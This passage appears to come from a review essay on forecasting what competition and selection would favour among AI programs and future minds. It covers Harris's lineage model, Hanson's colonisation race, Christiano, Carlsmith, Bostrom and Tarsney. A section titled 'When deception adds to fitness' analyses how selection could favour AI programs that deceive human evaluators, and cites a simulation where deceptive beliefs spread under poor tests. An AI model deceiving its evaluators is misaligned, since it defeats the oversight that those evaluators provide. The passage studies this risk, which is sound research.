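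The branches of the tree never rejoin, so each program can appear in only one generation. A forecaster with a perfect model can therefore find out whether a particular program will ever appear by running the model to that program's generation, which makes the question decidable in Day's terms.

Fitness is harder to predict. Suppose that every program has exactly one possible successor and that fitness along this line is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Average fitness then falls towards zero. Selection cannot prevent this, because each generation has only one kind of program to select from. Harris grants that it seems odd for an AI system to design less capable successors, but points out that a temporary loss of fitness could be necessary for later success.

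### The growth of a whole lineage

A program's own fitness can be a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Suppose program X has fitness 2 and all its descendants have fitness 1, while program Y has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.1. If both start with one unit, X's lineage doubles in the first generation and then stays the same size. Y's lineage grows by 10% per generation after the first and overtakes X's in the ninth.

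To capture this difference, Harris defines the lineage exponent, the long-run growth factor per generation of all the descendants of one program. If *Z*(*s*) is the size of the lineage after *s* generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is the value that

*Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*)

approaches as *s* increases. It is 1 for X and 1.1 for Y. The exponent is also a geometric mean, like the one that ranked plants in a variable climate. In each generation one takes the ordinary average fitness of the program's living descendants, and then the geometric mean of these averages over many generations.

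A program's exponent can never be higher than its parent's, because all the program's descendants also belong to the parent's lineage.

Harris illustrates the idea with a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors, one slightly fitter than itself and one slightly less fit. The root has fitness 1. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/8, and so on:

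| Program | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 2 |
| Up | 1.5 | 2 |
| Down | 0.5 | 1 |
| Up, up | 1.75 | 2 |
| Up, down | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Down, up | 0.75 | 1 |
| Down, down | 0.25 | 0.5 |

No program reaches fitness 2, but a long enough unbroken series of upward steps comes arbitrarily close to it. Each program's exponent is the highest fitness that its descendants can approach. Once a line has come close to its limit, all later steps together can change its fitness only slightly, so its descendants stay near the limit and outgrow the others.

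A lineage that takes even one downward step therefore ends up as a negligible share of the population. Descendants of the "up" program make up 50% of the first generation, 75% of the second, 90% of the third and about 96% of the fourth. Eventually, almost the whole population will also descend from "up, up", and later from "up, up, up". A forecaster who knows the tree can predict these ancestors, even though half of all new successors are still downward steps.

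### Lineages without a long-run average

Some lineages have no exponent because their average growth never settles. In another of Harris's examples, a single line of programs alternates between blocks of generations with fitness 1 and blocks with fitness 2. If the blocks were all equally long, average growth would settle at the square root of 2, or about 1.41. But each block is so much longer than all the earlier ones combined that it dominates the average:

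| Block | Fitness | Length in generations | Average growth factor since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1 | 256 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 2 | 65,536 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 1 | About 4.3 billion | 1.00001 |

For such cases Harris defines an upper and a lower exponent, the highest and lowest levels to which the average keeps returning. Here the upper exponent is 2 and the lower is 1. If the average settles, the two exponents are equal.

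These numbers give tests for which lineage will win. Suppose that every living program descends from either S or T, which belong to the same generation:

- *Takeover*: if S's lower exponent is greater than T's upper exponent, S's share approaches 100% and T dies out.
- *Survival*: if S's upper exponent is greater than T's upper exponent, S survives, and its share comes arbitrarily close to 100% again and again. But T may keep making comebacks.

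Harris does not discuss partial orders, but one follows from the takeover test. Each lineage has a range of growth factors, from its lower exponent to its upper one. Consider three lineages:

| Lineage | Lower exponent | Upper exponent |
|---|---|---|
| J | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| K | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| L | 1.3 | 1.5 |

L's whole range lies above J's, so L would take over from J. K's range overlaps with both, so the test cannot rank K against either. The plants P and Q were unranked because each did better in a different kind of weather. Here every program has a single fitness number, but K is unranked because those numbers change along each line of descent.

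One lineage can still win when the two lineages' ranges overlap. For example, if both go through the blocks in the table but S's average fitness is always 1.1 times T's, S takes over. A forecaster could see this by comparing the two generation by generation. One lineage can also win when the exponents are equal. Harris compares a line of programs that always has fitness 1 with another whose fitness is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. Both have an exponent of 1, but the second line's share shrinks towards zero.

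In other cases no winner ever emerges. Suppose that one line follows the blocks in the table, while a rival has fitness 2 whenever the first has fitness 1, and fitness 1 whenever the first has fitness 2. Both have a range from 1 to 2, and the lead alternates between them forever. In a real set of computers, however, the trailing line would soon disappear. By the end of the fourth block, the leader would outnumber it by a factor with more than 19,000 digits. As in the uneven game of rock, paper, scissors, the mathematical model lets a line recover from a population share too small for any real population.

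### A condition that makes fitness predictable

Harris finds two conditions that together ensure that average fitness approaches the highest value that any program in the tree can reach or approach. First, there must be an upper limit on the fitness that programs can reach. Second, every program must have at least some fixed probability, written *η* (the Greek letter eta), of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies.

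To see why this works, suppose that the highest reachable fitness is 2 and *η* is 0.1. We can divide the population into locked programs with fitness above 1.9 and all other programs. Some program with fitness above 1.9 must eventually appear. If its fitness is 1.95, the number of its locked copies multiplies by 1.95 each generation.

The rest of the population can multiply by at most 1.9 per generation. This is immediate for programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less. An unlocked program with a higher fitness, up to 2, loses at least a tenth of its offspring to the locked group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the rest. The locked group therefore takes over, and its size relative to the rest doubles at least every 27 generations or so. The same argument works for 1.99, 1.999 and any other level below 2.

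Locking prevents a lineage from losing fitness it has gained. A weaker condition, which Harris calls *η*-preservation, requires only that every program have at least a probability *η* of producing a successor as fit as itself. That successor need not be locked, so most of its own successors can still be less fit. In one of Harris's examples, the highest fitness is 1 and some programs always have it. With both of the example's parameters set to one half, the population's average fitness alternates between 0.4 and 0.625 forever. Preservation guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean will be at least *η* times the highest reachable fitness, a lower bound of 0.5 in this case.

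Under locking, a forecaster can predict the level of fitness but not always the design that achieves it. If two very different programs tie for the highest fitness, their locked copies grow equally fast, and the final mixture depends on how early and how often each appeared. Harris adds that in some constructed examples with locking, competing lineages keep overtaking each other, so even the shares of the main lineages never settle.

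Harris's theorem does not give the value of the highest reachable fitness, so a forecaster who sees fitness level off cannot tell whether it is near that limit or will later rise much further.

The theorem also doesn't predict how long the outcome will take. It treats the population as infinitely divisible, so a program counts as reachable even if its chance of appearing is one in 10^50. In the model, such a program starts with a tiny share and, with a 5% advantage, would catch up with its rivals in about 2,400 generations, whereas in reality nobody would ever have run it.

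The upper limit on fitness is also essential. Without one, locking guarantees that average fitness will at some time exceed any given level, but not that it will stay above that level, and most programs may still do badly. Suppose that every program on a main line passes 10% of its offspring to locked copies, 1% to a much fitter successor and 89% to programs that cannot reproduce. If fitness along the line rises fast enough, the newest program's offspring always outnumber everything that came before. At any given time, about 89% of the population then cannot reproduce, however high average fitness climbs. Harris leaves open whether average fitness could also keep returning to low levels.

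With locking and a limit on fitness, the level of fitness is predictable even though new programs never run out. Without the limit, it is not guaranteed to be predictable.

### When deception adds to fitness

A program with high fitness is not necessarily useful, because fitness depends only on what people reward. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of contributions from genuine capability and from deceiving human evaluators. Under locking with limited fitness, selection maximises both.

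Suppose that capability can add up to 5 to a program's fitness and deception can add up to 2. Average fitness must then approach 7, so capability's average contribution must approach 5 and deception's must approach 2.

This result assumes that a program can have any combination of capability and deception, and that the two evolve independently. If a program lost two units of fitness from capability for every unit it gained by deception, the fittest programs would not deceive. The model shows that selection can favour deception when people reward it, but how strongly it does so depends on such trade-offs.

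The result also complicates the comparison with domestication, because it arises even though humans fully control reproduction. In 2026 Boudry debated a related question with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who had warned about AI systems that can evolve. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralised human control. But in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) they argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will be able to judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

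In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also selected for behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He denies that language models deceive in the biological sense, because a deployed model's spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. Harris's model assumes the opposite, that evaluators' opinions decide which programs leave descendants. Both could be right about different stages of development. Misleading a customer may have no effect on which model the developer builds on next, while misleading the developer's own evaluators could have a large one.

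Rare failures can also outweigh high average fitness in Harris's model. If 999,999 programs each do one unit of good and one program does ten million units of harm, the total is about minus nine million. Harris proves that average usefulness becomes predictable along with fitness if a program's expected usefulness varies smoothly with its fitness and has limits in both directions. If the possible harm has no limit, even a small chance of one catastrophic program can outweigh the good done by all the others.

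As a partial remedy, Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still find ways to score well without doing the intended job, but selection would no longer specifically favour programs that deceive people.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a simulation to show how the quality of tests affects the outcome of selection. Each simulated model has a set of "beliefs" that affect both its test score and the good or harm it does. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. When scores and real effects were unrelated, the expected share of deceptive beliefs was 25% at the start, and selection raised it to about 35%. When the two matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. In the basic version of the simulation, stronger selection mainly made the population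 settle sooner and had little effect on the final share.

### What the tree leaves out

Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. The programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to each other's strategies. They cannot change how they design successors in response to other programs or to human behaviour. Lineages cannot merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems.

The ban on merging matters because Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to share improvements widely. If a program combines code from two lineages, its descendants belong to both. The lineages then overlap, so the takeover test no longer applies to them. Sharing might therefore make it harder to say which lineage has taken over, even if it also makes it easier to predict which improvements will spread.

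The model also assumes that a program's fitness does not depend on which other programs are running. Fitness can still reflect the conditions of the program's time, such as the price of computing or the tasks that people want done, because each program belongs to one generation. The assumption rules out competitive cycles and other effects of changing rivals.

That assumption is most plausible while humans allocate resources by a fixed standard. In the abstract quoted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues call this a "breeder" scenario and contrast it with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In an ecosystem, a program might succeed by exploiting a weakness in whichever rival was then common, as the killer yeasts did. Even under human control, people might reward a program for beating its competitors, or change what they reward.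 A program's fitness could then change even if a locked copy preserved its code, and Harris's proof that fitness approaches its highest reachable value would no longer apply.

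## Forecasts of what competition would select among future minds

When nobody controls which minds reproduce, competition may determine what the future contains. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi (2025) calls this an evolutionary future, where competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi gives the spread of farming as an example. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone came to live by farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers.

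A forecaster who knew how much food each way of life produced could have predicted that farming would spread, but would have found it much harder to predict what farmers would believe or enjoy.

Forecasting which future minds competition would select requires a measure that ranks the competitors, and the ranking must last long enough for selection to act on it. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *Experts Tackle Question of How Humans Will Evolve* says that forecasting human evolution would require knowing why some individuals leave more surviving descendants than others, and being sure that the same pressure would continue for hundreds or thousands of generations. Assadi adds that technology now changes so fast that conditions shift before the institutions best suited to them can take over.

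### Hanson's race through space

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the economist Robin Hanson tries to describe how some of our descendants will live in a million years. He thinks innovation is too unpredictable to forecast technology through even a few more doublings of the economy. He therefore assumes that by then our descendants will long since have reached hard physical limits, so that technology hardly improves and almost everyone has it.

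The economy has doubled roughly every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. At that pace, it would double about 67,000 times in a million years, growing by a factor with some 20,000 digits. Growth like today's must therefore stop long before then. Technology could still keep changing, with people inventing new designs while total output stayed flat.

Hanson's other main assumptions are:

- Nothing travels faster than light, and no aliens stand in the way.
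- Useful resources lie at "oases", such as stars, with near-empty space between them.
- Colonists spread by sending out "seeds", which might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. A seed that arrives safely develops its oasis until it can launch seeds of its own.
- Conquering an occupied oasis costs more than it yields.
- No central power controls the colonists.

The last assumption depends on technology levelling off. As long as the region around Earth keeps improving its technology, it can send out faster and better-armed ships to overrun colonists who break its rules. Once technology levels off, colonists who leave fast enough are out of reach, and if they differ enough in their habits and goals, a race begins.

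The race ranks colonists by their speed of advance. Suppose one group travels at a tenth of the speed of light, crosses 10 light-years at a time and spends 100 years at each oasis. Each cycle takes 200 years, so the group advances at 5% of the speed of light. Another group spends two extra years at each oasis enjoying itself. After 500,000 years it is about 250 light-years, or 25 stops, behind and has only the resources the faster group left.

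Hanson's mathematical model has five ingredients: where the oases are, how fast a colony's resources grow, how many resources a seed requires, how often seeds fail on the way, and how likely a seed is to win and hold its target. He then looks for a consistent pattern in which colonists choose the number, type and timing of their seeds to found as many successful colonies as possible, given what the others are doing. Most of the ingredients specify only the direction of an effect, for example that seeds fail more often the farther they go, so the conclusions describe general behaviour rather than exact speeds or dates.

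At the leading edge, colonists all behave nearly alike and spend almost nothing on luxuries. They launch new seeds when their colony's growth slows. On average, only one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony, because colonists whose seeds survived more often could have traded some safety for speed. Colonists who fall behind take bigger risks, since only an unlikely success can bring them back to the front.

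The forecast becomes vague far behind the edge, where some colonists may give up the race and settle. Leaving a few settlers behind hardly slows the leaders, so selection has little effect on which colonists stay or what they do. The settlers can also defend their oases against invaders. Hanson concludes that their strategies could be "somewhat arbitrary".

Yet these settled regions would make up most of the colonised volume. An outer shell one hundredth of the radius thick contains only about 3% of a sphere's volume, so the model's most definite predictions apply to a small minority of our descendants.

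Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. He declines to forecast their art, their languages or the kinds of minds they will have. Those minds might be far larger or smaller than ours, or consist of millions of parts.

### If technology keeps improving or strategies form a cycle

If technology doesn't reach a limit, early leaders may not keep their lead. Suppose colonists leave Earth at 5% of the speed of light, and others leave 1,000 years later at 10%. The second group catches up after another 1,000 years, when both are 100 light-years out. The best strategy might then be to wait, and the eventual winner would depend on machines that nobody has invented yet.

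Speed alone cannot produce a competitive cycle, because it ranks all strategies on one scale. Fighting could produce one if fast, unarmed colonists outran slow, armoured ones, the armoured colonists defeated raiders, and the raiders destroyed the fast colonists. As with the toxic bacteria, the outcome would depend on how much each type gained and lost and on how the types were mixed spatially.

Hanson's assumptions make this unlikely at the leading edge, where colonists have empty oases ahead of them and rarely meet. He expects crowding further back, and perhaps equivalents of predators and parasites, but leaves that ecology out of the model. He also allows that destroying an oasis with long-distance weapons might take few enough resources to be practical, even if nobody could profit by conquering it.

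The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, doubts that competitiveness is a single scale. He says that it can run in cycles, and that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. The shark and gorilla illustrate a milder problem than a cycle, because anyone who knows where they will fight can rank them, as with the plants P and Q.

### Whether evolved minds would want descendants

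While the frontier model predicts a way of life, Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) predicts what future minds will want. He argues that evolution selects creatures that act roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted to have more descendants than their rivals. Humans do this through a mix of habits and desires that they don't understand well. Hanson thinks a mind that knew it wanted descendants would be better at working out how to have them in varied and changing surroundings. He concludes that, with enough further selection, our descendants will probably come to directly value having descendants.

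Hanson applies this to artificial as well as biological minds, and to almost any society. If a mob punishes everyone who breaks its norms, selection will favour minds that please the mob. If a government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour minds that gain influence over it. In both cases, these minds would treat pleasing others as a means of having more descendants. Hanson sees no way to avoid this except to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which he thinks would risk a slow decline.

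Almost by definition, selection favours creatures whose behaviour leaves many descendants, though a desire for descendants may not be what motivates that behaviour. Bostrom notes that people who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs as often as they could, and few people do. He thinks that if technology and society stayed as they are now, humans might evolve a direct desire for reproductive success. But they might instead evolve a strong dislike of contraception, or a culture that favoured large families might spread first.

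All three motives would raise the birth rate, so a forecast of more births could be right even if the forecaster named the wrong motive. Hanson's point about changing surroundings favours the direct desire, since a dislike of contraception would be useless to minds that reproduce by copying themselves. But his conclusion holds only if surroundings keep changing and minds can reason about distant consequences with little effort. In a later addition to the post, he accepts that competition may have many possible equilibria, and that in some of them maximising reproduction might also serve other values, but he doubts that such an equilibrium would be easy to maintain.

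### Christiano's case that selection favours patience

In an older argument, quoted at length in Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano instead concludes that selection may do little to favor one long-term goal over another. Agents with almost any such goal have the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend themselves. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people cannot let a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself take all the resources first, so both will compete in much the same way.

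Animals rarely plan far ahead, so they did not evolve this way. An animal inclined to help others does so immediately, and leaves fewer descendants than one inclined to seek food or mates. A mind that can plan could put off helping until it had secured its position.

Christiano concludes that selection favours patience. Suppose two investors both earn 5% a year, but at the end of each year one spends 1% of her wealth and the other spends 3% of his. If they start equal, she has 7.7 times as much as he does after a century, and about 27,000 times as much after 500 years. A forecaster cannot infer from her growing fortune what she will eventually buy with it.

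Christiano and Hanson could agree about how future minds would behave during the competition, since both expect them to pursue survival and resources. Their disagreement about final values comes from different assumptions on three questions:

- *Does the competition ever end?* A patient altruist has to start spending on others at some point. If rivals are still competing then, the altruist loses ground. If every survivor holds territory that nobody can take, the altruist can spend freely.
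- *Do other values cost anything in the meantime?* Christiano's argument works best if an altruist can copy every strategy that a selfish rival uses.
- *Can minds pass on their values unchanged?* Waiting a million years to do good is pointless if one's successors will want something else by then.

Hanson's own frontier model gives some support to Christiano's view on the first question. Once the frontier has passed them, settlers can hold their oases, so selection no longer forces them to spend everything on expansion.

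Tomasik agrees that far-sighted altruists might remain competitive, but he doubts that patience gives them much of an advantage. Corporations and rich individuals can plan shrewdly without caring about the year one million, and egoists who expected to live for billions of years would be as patient as any altruist. So he expects altruism to survive as a minority value.

Tomasik also distrusts theoretical arguments for large changes, because convincing arguments for opposite conclusions are often easy to construct. His starting guess is that the future mix of selfish and altruistic forces will resemble the mix among powerful people today. This caution is sensible, but he also gives a reason to doubt that today is typical. He calls the present an "age of spandrels" because much of what people do is a by-product of past evolution that selection has not yet acted on. If resource limits bring back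 intense competition, he expects concern for the powerless to fade.

### When good values are a handicap

Carlsmith examines what Christiano calls the "strategy-stealing assumption", that altruists can copy any strategy their rivals use. A being that wants to maximise happiness and one that wants to maximise paperclips could compete for resources in exactly the same way, and differ only in how they finally used them.

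Carlsmith's main counterexample is a mind with "locust-like" values, which wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning a whole galaxy makes the journey to the next one 1% faster. The happiness maximiser and the paperclip maximiser would both refuse to burn it because they want to use it, and they could agree with each other not to race. The locust would burn the galaxy and has no reason to agree to do otherwise. In Hanson's race, a disadvantage of about 1% put a group 25 stops behind.

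Carlsmith adds that a good agent may be handicapped if it refuses to lie or exploit others, has to protect fragile biological humans, or stops to reflect while a rival acts. He concedes that he chose the rival values to make the problem as hard as possible and that real competition might never produce them.

Nobody knows whether wasting a galaxy would bring any advantage. A commenter on the published talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that space conflict favours defenders. If it does, locusts could not take what others already held. On that view, leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith finds such confidence about space warfare surprising.

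### Whether values and competition ever separate

If minds could pass on their values perfectly and without any disadvantage, competition might eventually stop affecting what they want. Assadi argues that artificial minds might manage this because they need not age or die, error-correcting codes can protect stored information, and an AI system whose goals had drifted could go back to an earlier version.

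Bostrom agrees that such methods could reduce copying errors to almost nothing, but points out that values can change in other ways. A perfectly copied mind may still learn something, gain a new ability or combine its parts with those of another mind, and the effect on its goals may be unpredictable. Assadi also warns that if future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains.

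Checking every successor therefore takes resources, and, as Carlsmith notes, a mind that doesn't care whether its successors' values change can save them. Suppose careful minds check their successors so thoroughly that values never change, and their resources grow by 10% per generation. Careless minds skip the checks and their resources grow by 12%, but a few of their successors end up with different values.

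If 1% of the successors change, the careless minds that keep their original values still grow by 10.9% per generation, faster than the careful ones. If 3% change, they grow by only 8.6%, slower than the careful ones. The two grow equally fast when about 1.8% change. But if the changed successors are just as productive and careless, the careless minds as a group grow by 12% at either rate of change, and the ratio of their resources to those of the careful minds doubles about every 39 generations.

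If minds had to spend substantial resources checking that their values stayed the same, those that skipped the checks would have an advantage. Selection would then favour minds that cared little about preserving their values, and the changes in their values would give it new variety to act on. Competition might therefore never stop shaping values. If the checks took almost no resources, the advantage of skipping them would disappear. Nobody can yet measure how much checking would take, because these minds do not exist.

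Even a temporary period of competition could have lasting effects. Assadi points out that competition might change what the leading actors want before anyone stops it. Those actors would then choose the future based on values that competition had already shaped.

Values can also drift when selection hardly acts on them. Tomasik notes that human values have changed considerably in recent times, although few of the changes much affected how many children people had. The Shakers, a religious group that forbade procreation, are an exception. *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, a post on Hanson's blog, suggests that weak cultural selection over the last few centuries has let people drift back towards the attitudes of foragers. So even if selection does not act on final values, a forecaster cannot assume that today's values will last.

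### Mindless outsourcers, and all work and no fun

Bostrom's two scenarios concern what efficiency might remove from future minds. Both involve uploads, which are computer copies of human minds.

In the first scenario, *The Mindless Outsourcers*, technology can separate an upload's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that needs arithmetic hires an arithmetic module, and others hire specialists to write for them or make their decisions. Standard modules work together more easily, so competition favours standardisation. Uploads that prefer to do everything themselves gradually lose out. The result could be an enormously complex economy in which nobody is conscious.

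In *All-Work-And-No-Fun*, minds stay conscious but lose what makes life worth living. Humour, love, games and art grew out of tendencies that were useful in our evolutionary past, but in a future economy the fittest minds might do nothing but repetitive, intense work.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that play and art would survive as signals of a mind's qualities. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it, and much human display may work in the same way. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but advanced minds may reproduce without sex. Second, inspectors might be able to check a mind's qualities directly, much as lenders today rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches. Third, a signal that uses up resources need not be worth having. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, competed for status by publicly destroying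 accumulated wealth.

If conscious, playful minds are outcompeted, they might die out, or they might only become a shrinking share of the population. Suppose they start as 99% of the population and their number grows by 1% a year, while the number of tireless workers grows by 2%. After 1,000 years, the playful minds are only about 0.5% of the population, but there are about 21,000 times as many of them. Growth must stop once resources run out, and what happens next depends on whether the workers can take what the playful minds own.

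Bostrom doubts that the playful minds could keep their property forever, but he does not think their lower efficiency means they must go extinct. Unlike plants, minds can form alliances, and advanced minds might be able to commit to them permanently. Some playful minds might join the winning side on terms that protected them for good, in which case ranking minds by productivity would give the wrong forecast.

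These scenarios are not predictions. Bostrom writes that his paper "will not claim that this is what will happen". He wants to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, and recommends agnosticism. He says that we have no strong reason to believe or to deny that competition would favour such minds by default. (His proposed remedy, a singleton, belongs to the next section.)

The outsourcing scenario depends on two unanswered questions. One is whether the most efficient minds would be bundles of separate modules. Bostrom accepts that bundles roughly the size of a human mind might be the most efficient, for instance if a mathematics module worked well only with a language module made to fit it. The other is whether a highly capable mind can lack consciousness. Carlsmith thinks any mind able to model itself and the world may be conscious to some degree, in which case even a world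 of locusts would contain a great deal of consciousness.

### Which forecasts are sturdier

The forecasts differ in how they rank competitors and in what they assume will make the ranking last:

| Forecast | Ranks competitors by | Assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier colonists (Hanson) | Speed of advance | Technology stops improving, and colonists rarely fight |
| Minds that want descendants (Hanson) | Number of descendants | Selection continues long enough to replace a jumble of desires with one explicit goal |
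| Patient minds (Christiano) | Resources saved for later | Minds can preserve their values until it is safe to spend |
| Locusts (Carlsmith) | Speed of growth and consumption | Waste brings an advantage that defence cannot cancel |
| Outsourcers or joyless workers (Bostrom) | Productivity | The most efficient minds lack consciousness or pleasure |

Forecasts that rest on physical limits need the fewest guesses about minds. Bostrom argues that uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double in days. If it doubled every week, it would grow about 4.5 million billion times in a year. Resources could not keep up, because even if colonists spread at the speed of light, their resources would grow only as a fixed power of the time elapsed. Unless something restrained copying, average income would fall until uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves often.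 This holds whatever the uploads want and whether or not they are conscious.

Forecasts that dominated strategies will lose are robust for a similar reason. Colonists will not be at the leading edge if they travel more slowly, build weaker colonies and lose more seeds than a rival, with no advantage in return.

A strategy that is worse in every respect would not last, but this reasoning applies to competitors and not to whole societies. An outcome that is worse for everyone can still last. In an arms race, Carlsmith notes, both sides might prefer smaller arsenals and still keep building, because neither can safely stop alone.

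A comment on *Moloch and the Pareto Optimal Frontier* suggests that progress may at first improve both competitiveness and the fulfilment of human values, until neither can improve further except at the other's expense. After that, the world might move toward either one. A forecaster who knew that the world had reached this point would still not know which way it would go.

A forecast that names a winning kind of mind has to establish which design is most efficient among designs that nobody has built, and that no later design or new set of rivals will change the answer. It also depends on having many competitors. Beren Millidge's 2025 *Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* calls a future with many competitors "AI polytheism", in contrast to "AI monotheism", in which a single AI system pulls ahead by repeatedly improving itself.

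Assadi offers a way to estimate how likely unrestrained competition is. A world government, strong cooperation between powers, or a lasting advantage for defenders could prevent it. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without them, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. If each had a 50% chance of being missing, given that the previous ones were missing, that chance would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Allowing for a 10% chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses control to AI reduces this to about 11%.

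Assadi endorses no particular numbers and argues only that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence about at least one of the three. Even if the estimate were high, it would remain unclear what kind of mind would win. The 11% would have to be divided among Hanson's colonists, Carlsmith's locusts, both of Bostrom's scenarios and every outcome nobody has thought of.

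## What the limits mean for planning

Planners who cannot forecast which forms will win a long competition cannot tailor their plans to the winner. Laws written for Hanson's colonists would be useless in a world of Bostrom's outsourcers. But many plans need only a more modest forecast.

A planner needs to predict what difference a choice will make to something that matters. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2020) points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that some predictions about the far future are easy to make but don't help with this. In a billion years the observable universe will almost certainly contain between 100 and 10^100 stars, but nobody can change that number. Someone who shines a laser pointer into the sky can predict that some of its light will be crossing a particular region of space a billion years from now, but that light will not matter to anyone.

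A planner can sometimes predict the effect of an action even when the outcome is unpredictable. A doctor who vaccinates a child can predict that she is more likely to reach 70 without knowing anything about the life she will lead. An outcome can also be predictable when a planner's action has no lasting effect on it. In rock, paper, scissors, if a win adds more to fitness than a defeat takes away, the population ends up with equal shares from any mixture of the three types. This makes the outcome easy to forecast, but it also means that changing the starting shares has no lasting effect.

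### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of human history. The blog post *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes the argument and uses it against planning for the far future. Its main steps are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
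2. Nobody can predict, by scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper thought the second step almost obvious, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state next century's discoveries now would already have made them. He gave a formal proof elsewhere, and credited its method to a conversation with or letter from Alan Turing in about 1950.

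The second step is convincing when applied to what a discovery will contain, but less convincing when applied to whether someone will make one. An engineer can expect a better battery within 20 years without knowing its chemistry, though that forecast may be wrong.

Popper said that his argument applies only to developments that the growth of knowledge influences. He allowed that social scientists can predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

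In reply to an earlier post in the same series, Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that astronomers and climate scientists already make successful long-range forecasts. He thought forecasting AI development was harder than forecasting the climate, but not a different kind of task. The blog post argues that those scientists rely on physical laws, which always hold, while forecasts of technology extend trends, which stop. For example, a child who grows from one foot tall at age one to two feet at age two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

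The distinction is useful, but less tidy than the post suggests. The climate in 2100 depends on emissions, which depend in turn on future inventions, so climate scientists forecast what will happen if emissions follow a given path. Forecasts about selection can take the same form. If one variant leaves more descendants than another, it will spread as long as nothing else changes, but later inventions may change the other conditions.

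Some long-run predictions don't require predicting future knowledge. Without guessing what anyone would invent, Hanson concluded that the economy cannot keep doubling every 15 years for a million years. Popper's argument is therefore a strong objection to predicting the winner of a long competition, but a very weak one to predicting limits that follow from physics.

### How long an effect lasts

Tarsney examines an objection to longtermism, the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their choices could affect the far future. The argument for longtermism is that the future could be very long, since even on a cautious estimate Earth will support complex life for another 500 million years. The objection is that the effects of present choices may fade so quickly that they hardly count.

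He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Giving it to people in extreme poverty would do about as much good as 3,000 extra years of healthy life, which he treats as one unit of value. The other option is to reduce the risk that humanity dies out, for example through research on pandemics. That succeeds if, a thousand years from now, an intelligent civilisation exists that would not have existed otherwise.

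Later events can cancel this effect. A civilisation that the research saved might destroy itself anyway. Or, if humans had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere to take their place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. If such events happen at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the chance that an effect lasts *t* years is

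exp(−*rt*).

At a rate of 0.001 a year, or one event per thousand years on average, an effect has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is exp(−10), about 0.005%.

In Tarsney's *steady state* model, people stay on Earth and civilisation produces the same value, *v*, every year. Let *p* be the amount by which the money raises the chance of survival. Multiplying each year's value by the chance that the effect has lasted, and adding up the years, gives a total of approximately

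*p* × *v* ÷ *r*.

To estimate *p*, Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance of survival would rise by at least one percentage point. People will have about 10^16 working hours in that time, and $1 million buys about 20,000 of them. The money would therefore raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10^−14, or one in 50 trillion. He sets *v* at six billion years of healthy life per year, or two million units. The total is then 0.00000004 ÷ *r*, so the research does more good than the cash only if cancelling events happen less than once in 25 million years.

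In his *cubic growth* model, people begin to settle other stars a thousand years from now and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the average star supports 300 million people. The research now does more good if *r* is below about 0.000182, or one event in 5,500 years:

| Cancelling events per year | Chance that an effect lasts 10,000 years | Value if people stay on Earth | Value if people settle other stars |
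|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Practically zero | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 0.00004 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 37% | 0.0004 | 11 |
| 0.00001 | 90% | 0.004 | 111,000 |
| 0.000001 | 99% | 0.04 | 158 million |

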